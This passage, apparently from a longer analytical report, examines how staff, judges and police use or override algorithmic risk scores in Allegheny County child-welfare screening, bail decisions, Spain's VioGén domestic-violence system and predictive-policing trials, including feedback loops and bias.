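Critics compare what the tool would have done alone with what staff did when using it. The Pulitzer Center reports that the tool alone would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. According to Fogliato and colleagues, staff using the tool investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. The county replies that the tool was never meant to decide alone and that the fair comparison is with staff who had no tool. That is the right comparison for judging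 the tool's introduction, but the critics' figures are still a good reason not to turn the defaults into automatic decisions, because the screeners' own judgment kept the racial gap smaller than it would have been with the tool alone.

Other objections concern the data. Public agencies know most about people who use public services, so poor families leave more records for the tool to count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarizes an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found households with disabled residents received higher scores. The county's 2024 review describes discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers said that such tools widen surveillance and that the money would do more good if given directly to families. The county considers many of these concerns unjustified and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. But that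 evidence does not resolve the objections about surveillance and spending, which are about what a child-protection agency should do.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

The Allegheny studies show that screeners' decisions were better than the faulty scores, but improving on scores that work properly is harder. The studies also report averages, so they don't show which screeners' overrides help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addressed both problems in a study of bail judges, who decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial.

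Their measure compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

benefit of overriding = misconduct rate if the algorithm chose whom to release − misconduct rate among those the judge released.

Misconduct means missing court or committing a new offense before trial. Using the same release rate matters because a judge who jails almost everyone will see little misconduct, whether or not the judge is good at identifying which defendants are risky.

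The court's records contain the second rate but not the first, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed. This is the selective labels problem from the heart attack study. The researchers could get around it because an algorithm treats everyone with the same score alike. They needed to know only what the average misconduct rate at each score would have been if judges had released everyone, not what each jailed person would have done.

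They estimated that average by comparing judges, since courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants with a certain score, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, while judges who release 90% see it in 18%. If the trend continues in a straight line, releasing all these defendants would produce a misconduct rate of 20%. The estimate depends on this extrapolation, so it is more trustworthy when some judges already release nearly everyone with that score.

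By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group, and a ban on overrides would have prevented their better decisions.

The better judges were more likely to use relevant private information, and they reacted less strongly to striking events. For example, a judge overreacts by jailing more people in the weeks after a released defendant commits a shocking crime, because one case is weak evidence about the next defendant. The researchers call their evidence on these differences suggestive, since they could not observe the judges' reasoning.

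We can't infer from these results how many child-protection screeners would beat a working tool. Screeners have the caller's account and often a long file, which may give them more useful private information than a judge gets at a short hearing. The study does show that an agency with enough cases should examine each practitioner's overrides separately, rather than decide for everyone at once whether overriding is good.

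### Why people who override rarely learn whether they were right

Practitioners cannot easily do this examination themselves. A judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may hear about it, but mainly if things go wrong. Because judges learn from experience only about their mistakes of leniency, they may become both harsher and more confident.

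Allegheny's screeners have had even less feedback to learn from. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, they did not hear what happened to a family after making a recommendation, whether or not the county investigated, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. A screener could override the tool for years and remember only one or two terrible cases, which would be a poor guide to the rest.

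De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*. A person supervises a machine and learns whether its advice was right only if they choose to act, as when a doctor orders a biopsy. The paper proves that under some conditions the person never learns whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it occasionally. Under other conditions, the person may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. More experience does not always correct either mistake, because the person's choices determine what evidence they see.

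In its 2024 review, the county said it planned to give screeners feedback on which overrides improve or weaken their decisions. This is fairly simple for overrides that lead to an investigation, because the county already records what the investigator found. Feedback on closed reports is much harder. Suppose staff override the high-risk default and close 100 reports without an investigation, and 15 of the children are in serious danger. Over the next six months, courts remove three of those 15 from their homes. Feedback based on removals would count 97 of the 100 overrides as correct, including 12 that left a child in danger.

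*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the first outside evaluation of the tool's effects, had a similar weakness. It counted a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The decision would therefore count as accurate even if the child was being abused and neighbors and teachers hadn't noticed.

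The county could learn more by investigating a small random sample of the reports that staff want to close against the tool's advice. This would show how often the overrides were right, but it would also put some families through an investigation that staff thought unnecessary. An experienced supervisor could instead reread a sample of the files without seeing the score or the original decision. This would spare families the intrusion, but it could not uncover dangers missing from the files.

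## Domestic violence risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a man who has attacked or threatened his current or former partner will do so again. The result helps determine how much protection she gets. Police can only raise the risk level, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County can override a default in either direction. VioGén started in 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces.

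### How VioGén works

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the 2019 version of the form, which has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether his threats have worsened in the last six months. Officers can also draw on witnesses and police records.

VioGén is mainly a conventional statistical tool. As González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021) explain in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime*, it adds up weighted answers:

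score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₅*x*₃₅.

Each *x* is 1 if the officer marks that indicator as present, and each *w* is a fixed weight for the indicator's importance. Cutoffs then turn the total into a risk level. In an earlier version of the form, medium risk began just above 21.886 points and extreme risk just above 45.284. Since 2019, a second calculation has estimated the danger of homicide and can raise the level automatically.

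Spain's Interior Ministry set the current rules in an order, *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025). The order states that the system uses no machine learning and that its cutoffs do not change with use. The table combines the order's reassessment deadlines with case numbers from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

| Level | Active cases, October 2026 | Usual deadline for the next assessment |
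|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 60 days with a court measure in force, 90 days without |
| Medium | 16,405 | 30 days |
| High | 1,026 | 7 days |
| Extreme | 20 | 72 hours |

Each risk level has mandatory protective measures. According to a 2024 *New York Times* investigation that The Star reprinted, women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls. A woman with a higher score can get patrols near her home, a place in a shelter and monitoring of the man's movements. In extreme cases, police guard her around the clock. Police can close a low-risk case if no court measure is in force and the officer sees no conditions that could lead to another attack.

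An officer may raise the risk level based on evidence the form does not cover, but may not lower it, so an officer who doubts a woman's story cannot reduce her protection. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) considers VioGén likely to count as high-risk under EU law. It describes the power to raise scores as a protection against unreliable answers, but this power protects women only if officers use it.

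### What a 95% acceptance rate can mean

Officers leave the score unchanged about 95% of the time. Officials gave the *New York Times* that figure, but both Eticas and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cite a 2014 study for it. The figure may therefore describe a form that police stopped using years ago.

Eticas concludes that officers are deferring to the system instead of using their own judgment. They may be, but officers who really agreed with the scores could also accept 95% of them. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and, in 50 cases, know of a serious danger that the form misses. If they raise those 50 scores, they are right to accept the other 95%. If they know of such a danger in 150 cases but still raise only 50 scores, they have accepted 100 scores they had good reason to reject.

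The rules also raise the acceptance rate. Officers who think a score is too high cannot lower it, so it counts as accepted. If they think it is too low, they can look for more information and fill in the form again before the file goes to court, so some disagreements may end in a new score instead of an override.

Lack of time is another plausible explanation. A commander in Seville told the *New York Times* that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a score creates more work because the stronger measures are mandatory. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload.

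Officers who fear being held responsible for a death have a reason to raise risk scores often, though few do. The same fear could also lead them to accept a low score, since they can point to it afterward. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on VioGén, told the newspaper that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility." Ujué Agudo, who studies AI's influence on decisions, said people treat the system's failures as human error. Neither comment is evidence of what officers expect.

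The ministry could collect data that would separate these explanations:

- **Deference or agreement:** Officers could record their own rating before seeing the score, as Agudo suggests. If most of these ratings match the score, the agreement is real. If officers choose "high" and then settle for "low," they are deferring.
- **Lack of time:** Researchers could compare busy and quiet shifts on which similar women came in. Fewer increases on busy shifts would point to workload.
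- **Fear of blame:** Officers could rate old files, some anonymously and some under their own names. A difference between the two would suggest that blame matters.

The cutoffs offer another way to test whether officers use their own judgment. Under the earlier version, a woman with 21.8 points was rated low risk and a woman with 21.9 was rated medium risk, though their cases could be almost identical. Officers who use their own judgment should raise the rating more often for women just below the cutoff than for women far below it. If they raise it equally rarely for both groups, they are probably following the assigned rating.

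Allegheny's screeners often investigated families whose displayed scores were wrongly low, but they could check the county's records. A Spanish officer may have little information beyond the account just entered in the form.

### Repeat attacks and killings

Until 2025, VioGén had a fifth risk level, below "low," which the *New York Times* translates as "negligible." According to ministry figures in the newspaper's investigation, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported further harm. The ratings put these two groups in the right order, but one woman in seven is a lot for a group labeled "low risk." The true rates are probably higher, since many women do not report attacks.

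Low-risk cases are so numerous that they may include most of the repeat attacks. If 8% to 14% of today's low-risk cases led to another attack, that would be roughly 7,200 to 12,500 cases. Only 1,046 cases are at high or extreme risk.

The risk levels have no stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration directly. Comparing harm rates between levels has the same problem as the pneumonia records, because women with higher scores get more protection. González-Prieto and colleagues point out that police cannot leave a control group unprotected.

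The *New York Times* found VioGén ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. The ratings still appear to contain some information, because about 90% of active cases were rated at those levels between 2016 and 2020. If the ratings contained no information, about 88 of the 98 women should have had negligible or low ratings.

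A rough calculation shows the difference. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the women who reported violence later died in such killings, or 30 in every 100,000. Dividing those deaths in the same proportions as the 98 cases gives:

| Rating | Women | Homicides | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 90,000 | 17 | about 2 in 10,000 |
| Medium or higher | 10,000 | 13 | 13 in 10,000 |

By this estimate, women with higher ratings were about seven times as likely to be killed as women with low ratings, even though most of the victims had low ratings. The estimate is crude, because the 98 cases are not a random sample and the 90% figure is based on open cases rather than first assessments. The ministry also objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

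The published validation results come mostly from VioGén's developers. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by the developers found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 for VioGén, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eticas cites an AUC of 0.80 for the newer homicide scale, which flagged 84% of the homicide cases and left 60% of the other cases unflagged.

In that study, 19% of the flagged cases were homicides. This percentage can't apply to everyone who reports violence, because it fits the other results only if about one case in ten was a homicide. At the real rate of 0.03%,

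Pr(homicide | flagged) = (0.84 × 0.0003) ÷ (0.84 × 0.0003 + 0.40 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600. Among 100,000 women, the scale would flag about 25 of the 30 future homicide victims, together with almost 40,000 other women. It would miss the other five.

### An outside audit and the ministry's reply

Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, asked for the data behind VioGén but did not get it. Instead, it interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers and studied public records on 126 women who had reported violence before their partners or former partners killed them.

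Its strongest criticism is that nobody independent had evaluated the system, which the ministry could fix by giving researchers access. The answers on the form may also be unreliable. More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, which many had answered while still in shock. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so the percentage may not hold for all women who answer it, but the ministry states in its rules that accuracy depends on the quality of the answers.

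Two other criticisms go beyond the evidence. Eticas says that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle. The designers did consider police resources when they set the cutoffs, but the number of women rated medium or higher still rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. Eticas also says that women without children got lower scores, but its data recorded protection orders, which judges grant, rather than scores. Among the homicide victims, 6 of the 21 without children had received protection, compared with 48 of the 100 with children, a difference that could be due to chance.

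The ministry told the *New York Times* that homicide is too rare to predict accurately and that VioGén has undeniably reduced violence. Government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, but other policies or changes in who reports violence may explain part of that fall. VioGén also schedules checks and shares information between agencies, which could protect women even if the score added nothing. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied the system, told AlgorithmWatch that it was among the best available, but later told the *New York Times* that its effectiveness was still unclear.

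### The 2025 overhaul

The new rules took effect on June 30, 2025, and removed the negligible level, whose Spanish name, *no apreciado*, means that police had detected no risk. The Ministerio del Interior acknowledges that the name was a poor fit, since some of these women later suffered serious attacks. "Low" now means the risk expected for an average woman among victims, allowing for some additional risk factors. A judge or a frightened woman who reads "low" is unlikely to know that the comparison is with other victims.

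The change in wording has not moved many women to a higher level. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of active cases were in the bottom two levels in November 2024. In October 2026, 83.7% were at the new low level.

Other changes may matter more. Officers should check the woman's account against other sources and mark as few answers as possible "not known." They must also tell her what her risk level is, which warning signs her case contains and what dangers she faces. In the Eticas interviews, 35% of the women had never learned their risk level.

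No independent evaluation of the new version seems to have come out. Elia reports that 13 of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners in 2026, as of November 23, had previously reported violence, and eight had restraining orders in force. Those numbers can't show whether the scores have improved, because they don't include the risk ratings these women received or the outcomes for everyone else. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a leading prosecutor considers VioGén 2 a good tool, but that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist yet.

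### When a low score ends the discussion

When a score is too high, the resulting visits and patrols give police a chance to discover the mistake. Police have less contact with a victim whose score is too low, so the mistake can last until the next attack.

A risk score can also influence people who never saw the form. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2022, Lobna Hemid got a restraining order despite a low score, but her husband moved to within 500 meters of her home and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score." Her husband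 killed her seven weeks after her report.

Hemid was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbors said police never questioned them. Anyone who later treated the score as a second opinion was relying on that same short interview. The official police guide, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), says that an assessment does not prove the reported facts, and by the same reasoning a low score does not disprove them.

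Describing a low score as "little evidence of risk recorded" rather than "low risk" limits the claim to what is in the woman's file. The score adds points for warning signs that officers mark as present, so an unanswered question may have the same effect as a "no." Suppose a woman has 12 points, and the questions that nobody could answer are worth another 18. Her full score could be anywhere from 12 to 30, which is low to medium risk under the earlier cutoffs.

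The screen could then show this message: "Officers recorded few warning signs, but 12 of 35 questions have no answer. The level could be medium if those answers were known." If officers had answered every question and spoken to witnesses, it would be fair to show this instead: "Officers found few warning signs. In past cases with this rating, about 14 in 100 women reported another attack." The ministry would need to update that figure for the new version. Both messages could include a question about whether the woman or the officer is worried about something the form does not cover. Nobody seems to have tested such wording with police.

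Some victims' groups want to abolish the low level, because reporting a violent man can provoke him. But with more than 100,000 women to protect, police can't guard them all, and officers would still have to choose whom to visit first if every case were rated high. A low score can reasonably put a woman later in that order, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a new threat, which the score could not have taken into account.

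## Crime forecasts for police patrols

VioGén rates the danger to women who have already gone to the police. Other police software forecasts where the next crimes will happen, so that officers can patrol there first. These forecasts can contradict what officers have learned from years of patrolling the same streets, and the records they are based on partly reflect where officers went before.

### A trial in Philadelphia

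*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested three ways of using forecasts from a program called HunchLab. The program divided the city into squares 500 feet on a side, little more than a block each. It used past crimes, the time and date, and local features such as bus stops and vacant houses to estimate how many crimes to expect in each square. For each eight-hour shift, it picked three squares in every police district.

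The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. One group worked without the forecasts. In the other three, officers heard at roll call which squares the program had picked. One of those three groups also assigned a marked police car to the squares, and another assigned an unmarked car. The trial covered daytime property crime in the summer of 2015 and evening violent crime the following winter. The researchers randomly assigned the districts again before the second phase.

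| Response to the forecast | Property crimes, compared with usual policing | Violent crimes, compared with usual policing |
|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll call | 11% more | 56% more |
| Officers told, plus a marked car | 31% fewer | 24% more |
| Officers told, plus an unmarked car | 13% more | 4% more |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The best estimate for marked cars is a 31% drop in property crime, but the data are compatible with anything from a 73% drop to a 78% rise. Crimes were too rare in such small areas for a clear answer. Ratcliffe later said the 31% amounted to about three crimes in three months, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), an account of a June 2024 workshop.

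Telling officers about the forecast had no detectable benefit by itself. They may have ignored it or been too busy answering calls to act on it. Researchers rode only in the cars assigned to the squares, so they could not tell which.

The trial also can't show whether the program chose better places than officers would have. No district assigned a car to places its own officers had picked, so any benefit may have come from the dedicated car rather than the forecasts. In the districts without forecasts, the program's squares and the blocks around them covered about 7% of the area and had 14% of the property crimes. That is twice the share expected from choosing at random, which an experienced officer would not do. The program might have done better without the trial's rules. It had to pick three squares even in quiet districts, and it had to vary them slightly from day to day because officers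 in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring.

### What officers knew about their beats

Researchers went on 101 shifts with officers assigned to the squares. In *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher report that many of the officers thought the whole idea of the forecasts was hopeless. One said, "No computer algorithm can interpret real life."

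Two officers objected that a murder had recently happened a block outside their square and that the program had not moved the square afterward. They expected another shooting nearby in retaliation. Research supports this expectation. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that in the two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another within 400 feet was 33% more likely than usual. HunchLab took recent crimes into account, but it may have given this one too little weight. The researchers did not check the officers' account against the program's forecasts.

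The same two officers complained that the program had sent them to roughly the same place three nights in a row and nothing had happened. This objection is much weaker, because an officer can't learn from a few shifts whether such a forecast is any good. In the five districts without forecasts, the areas in and around the program's squares had 24 violent crimes in 460 evening shifts, or about one in every 19 shifts. At that rate, the probability of three quiet nights in a row is about 85%, even if those areas were the most dangerous in their districts. The patrol car may also have kept trouble away.

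Officers also complained that following the forecast kept them from urgent calls they heard on the radio, and they felt they were letting their colleagues down. The rules allowed them to help officers who asked for backup, but many did not understand this at first. A more accurate forecast would not have settled that objection, though clearer instructions might have helped.

Some officers also learned about their districts from the forecasts. One officer who had worked in her district for years was surprised at how many streets she had never patrolled. Others had time to talk to residents, who told them about recent crimes. An officer's confidence that they know a beat may therefore be based on the parts where emergency calls have sent them.

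Officers readily accepted the department's crime maps, although the maps used the same crime data as the forecasts. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers can decide for themselves what a map of past crimes means, while a forecast seems to replace their judgment. The maps also didn't require anyone to spend a shift driving around three blocks. A department could show officers the past crimes behind each forecast and ask them what is missing from the records, though the trial did not test this.

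### Dutch staff who edited the forecasts

The problem was different in the Netherlands, where patrol officers came to trust the forecasts, but much of what they trusted was their colleagues' work. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes how this happened in one large city, where Waardenburg spent 410 hours observing police work.

The Dutch program, the Criminal Anticipation System, estimates the chance of crime in each 125-by-125-meter square over four-hour periods. It uses 50 variables, including crimes from the past three years, family incomes and the distance to the nearest known burglar. It shows the results on a colored map. The police expected patrol officers to struggle with it, so they assigned staff called intelligence officers to explain it.

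The maps needed editing as well as explanation. Sometimes they marked whole districts as high-risk, or predicted thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed. The intelligence officers couldn't see which variables had produced a result. They chose which areas and crimes to show, looked up possible suspects in other databases, and put everything on one slide for the briefing before a shift.

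Some of the intelligence officers' choices had little to do with risk. One had to choose between two areas that the program often flagged for burglary and two it had never flagged before. She and a colleague chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would find them more interesting. The officers at the briefing had no way of knowing that the program had also flagged the usual areas.

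At a briefing in June 2018, the slide listed a suspect in connection with a forecast of public nuisance. An intelligence officer had added him by hand. Several patrol officers objected that he was a much more serious criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. A briefing should bring out private information like this, but the commander replied that the intelligence department must have had a good reason, and the discussion ended.

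Patrol officers often thought the system was too complex for them to question. One had heard how many variables it used and said "that machine must really be a monster!" Another considered a local officer's advice subjective compared with the data, although the advice on the slide also depended on a colleague's opinions.

Editing the forecasts may well have improved them. Someone has to remove predicted car thefts from streets without cars, and an intelligence officer may know why a burglary pattern has ended. Waardenburg and colleagues did not measure whether the edited forecasts were more accurate or reduced crime. The problem was that the slide did not show who had decided what. Patrol officers can question a colleague's guess, but few will dispute a calculation they believe they can't understand.

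The slide could have separated the program's forecast from what people added: "The program flagged these four areas for burglary. We chose two that you have not visited recently. We added the suspect's name from another database, and the program made no prediction about him."

### How patrols produce their own evidence

Neither patrol officers nor intelligence staff can easily see a problem that develops over months. In a feedback loop, a system's predictions shape the data it later learns from. It can begin with a small difference in police records:

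1. The records show more drug offenses in one neighborhood than in another, perhaps because officers used to patrol it more.
2. The program forecasts more drug crime there and sends the next patrol.
3. The officers find someone with drugs and record the offense. Nobody is looking in the other neighborhood, so similar offenses there go unrecorded.
4. The program adds the new record to its data and becomes more confident in its forecast.

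The forecast and the officers' experience now agree, but both come from the same patrols. If an officer from the other neighborhood says drug use is just as common there, the records will seem to prove that officer wrong.

Police decisions can greatly change such records. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of New York, where arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. Someone reading only the arrest figures might have concluded that marijuana use had increased twentyfold. A drug arrest is a proxy outcome, like removal from home in Allegheny County.

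### The Oakland simulation

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used forecasts to look for drug crime. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which make aftershocks more likely nearby. For each small area, it calculates

expected crime rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of *θω*e^(−*ω* × time since the crime).

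Each recorded crime raises the area's expected crime rate, and the increase fades with time. The number *θ* sets the size of the increase, and *ω* sets how fast it fades.

To estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland without relying on police records, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the census. Drug users appeared to live all over the city, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were poor and not white.

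The algorithm's forecasts followed the police records. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, according to Isaac. In a city where people of different races live in different neighborhoods, location can produce a racial gap without any data on race. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol has nevertheless argued that its software can't cause civil rights violations of this kind because it uses no such data.

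The researchers then simulated the feedback loop by assuming that police would find 20% more crime in the areas they targeted. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most of the crime was in those areas.

In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum answers several objections, including that a map of where drug users live is a poor map of drug crime because people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded offenses were for possession, not selling. This makes the map a reasonable rough guide, but it can't show where people carry or sell drugs.

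The result about feedback doesn't depend on that map. If extra patrols find extra crime, the algorithm will favor the same areas even when the original records are accurate. But the result does depend on the 20% figure, which was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how strong the feedback would be in a real city.

PredPol's defenders also object that the company doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because they could compare police records with a health survey, and such data are hard to find for most crimes. Isaac cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime. Even so, the Oakland results are much weaker evidence about burglary, which victims usually discover for themselves.

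### Two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why the loop happens. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for the north of a town and black for the south. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only patrol to the area that matches its color. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

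Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and a patrol finds a crime on half its visits to either area. Because of past policing, the urn starts with nine red balls and one black. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the police add the new balls only after 200 visits.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Balls at the start | 9 | 1 |
| Visits | 180 | 20 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Balls after 200 visits | 99 | 11 |

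The north still has 90% of the balls. The police now have 11 times as many records, but these still make the north look nine times as bad. The table shows that the areas are equally bad, since patrols found a crime on half their visits to each. The urn doesn't reflect this because it includes only crimes, not visits.

If the police add a ball after each find, luck also matters, because an early run of finds in one area brings more patrols there, which find more crimes. Even if crime rates are equal, the north's share of the balls can settle almost anywhere, though the starting balls affect where it is likely to settle.

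If patrols find crime even slightly more often in one area than in another, the model eventually sends every patrol there. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another. A fair division would give the second area about 52% of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

That long run can take centuries. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each color and the police make one visit a day. By a rough calculation that ignores luck, the second area would need nearly 800 years to have twice as many balls as the first. The old records and early luck would matter far more during anyone's career.

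Larger differences take effect sooner, especially if the program discounts old records. Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimated drug-use rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day in two parts of Oakland, and gave each old ball a 1% chance of being removed per round. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved toward 100%.

### Correcting for where police went

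The correction is to count fewer of the crimes that patrols find in heavily patrolled areas. Each time a patrol finds a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If *p* is the north's share, the expected number of new balls per visit is

north: *p* × (chance of finding a crime in the north) × (1 − *p*)

south: (1 − *p*) × (chance of finding a crime in the south) × *p*.

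Both lines contain *p* × (1 − *p*), so the new balls reflect only the difference in crime rates. In the example, the police keep 10% of the 90 crimes from the north and 90% of the 10 from the south, or nine from each. The urn then has 18 red balls and 10 black, and the north's share falls from 90% to 64%. After another 200 visits it falls to about 55%, and it continues toward 50%.

The police could instead keep all the records and divide the crimes found in each area by its share of patrols. That gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for the north and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for the south. Either way, estimates for a rarely visited area depend on a few crimes, and no correction can help if police never go there.

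Ensign and colleagues also filtered the records they gave to PredPol's algorithm, without changing the algorithm. In simulations, its forecasts were still noisy, but they varied around the correct division of patrols instead of drifting away from it.

A real department would need to know where its officers had been and which crimes they had found themselves. Philadelphia could not have supplied the location data in 2015 because its patrol cars had no automatic location tracking.

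### Crimes that residents report

A homeowner usually notices a burglary whether or not a patrol car is nearby. Forecasts that use crimes reported by the public are therefore less exposed to the loop than forecasts that use crimes found on patrol.

Suppose one area has twice as much crime as another, so it should get 67% of the patrols. In Ensign and colleagues' equations, that area eventually gets 100% if the program learns only from crimes found on patrol. It gets 73% if reported crimes count equally and residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. The correction for patrols would remove the remaining error.

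The assumption about residents is doubtful. Isaac cites a long-running US survey in which victims said that police heard about only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes. Victims who were not white were less likely to report crimes. Researchers estimated that residents of minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A program trained on those calls might have rated the neighborhoods as safer than before.

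Police presence can also affect reporting. Isaac cites a study of 26 American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting of household thefts. This effect is far weaker than in the urn model, where a crime is recorded only if an officer is there.

The urn model also assumes that patrols don't prevent crime. If they do, a patrol that stops burglaries lowers the number of reports, and the program may then send it elsewhere instead of back to the same area. This is the same kind of error as in the pneumonia records. So officers who insist that a quiet street still needs them may be right.

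### Arrests in field trials

A trial in Los Angeles looked directly for biased arrests. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map marking 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. The map came from PredPol's type of algorithm on randomly chosen days and from a human crime analyst on the others, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and used data on crimes reported mostly by the public.

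In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the mapped areas.

Officers made about twice as many arrests in the areas the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose. The researchers attribute this to higher crime in the algorithm's areas, since arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. However, their crime count covers all types of crime, so it may include offenses that officers recorded only because they were present.

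The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps did not greatly change who was arrested. It can't show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The trial lasted five to eight months in each division, which may be too short for a slow feedback loop to develop.

A trial first reported in 2015 by Brantingham, Mohler and others compared an algorithm with experienced analysts at the same task, which the Philadelphia trial did not. Patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4% on average, compared with 3.5% for the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm was better. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.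 The institute also describes a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime.

In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill forecast serious violence in Pittsburgh. They considered it less prone to feedback than drug crime because its victims are likely to report it. Police made more than 24,000 patrols of the forecast areas in a year, and crime analysts found only four arrests during those patrols or in the half hour after them. The department told officers to talk with residents and avoid strict enforcement of minor offenses, so the low number may reflect that policy more than the forecasts.

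Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the patrolled areas than in similar areas that officers were not told about, a difference of 24 crimes. Half the areas had been violent for years, and police usually know about such places already. The other half were temporary hot spots, which a neural network predicted from recent crimes and emergency calls. In the comparison areas, officers without the forecasts patrolled the long-standing hot spots an average of 2.6 times a week and the temporary ones 1.2 times. Forecasts may therefore add most to officers' knowledge where violence is new, though patrols of the temporary hot spots prevented only about five crimes.

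### Current use

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told the National Academies workshop that many of the early forecasting programs have ended or changed. Police still use data to predict crime, but the predictions are now commonly part of everyday police software. Several speakers said the term "predictive policing" was no longer widely used. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, expected AI forecasts to become part of larger systems that combine many police tools.

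This could make it harder for officers to question findings that contradict their priorities. Philadelphia's officers knew that a program had chosen their three squares, but an officer whose software suggests a patrol route may not realize that the suggestion includes a forecast.

There is still little evidence that forecasts reduce crime. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the workshop about a review of 161 studies. Only six of them used random assignment to test a police response in the field, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. Most of the others checked forecasts against old records, which can't show whether sending police would help. Lee thought the evidence was not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about these systems.

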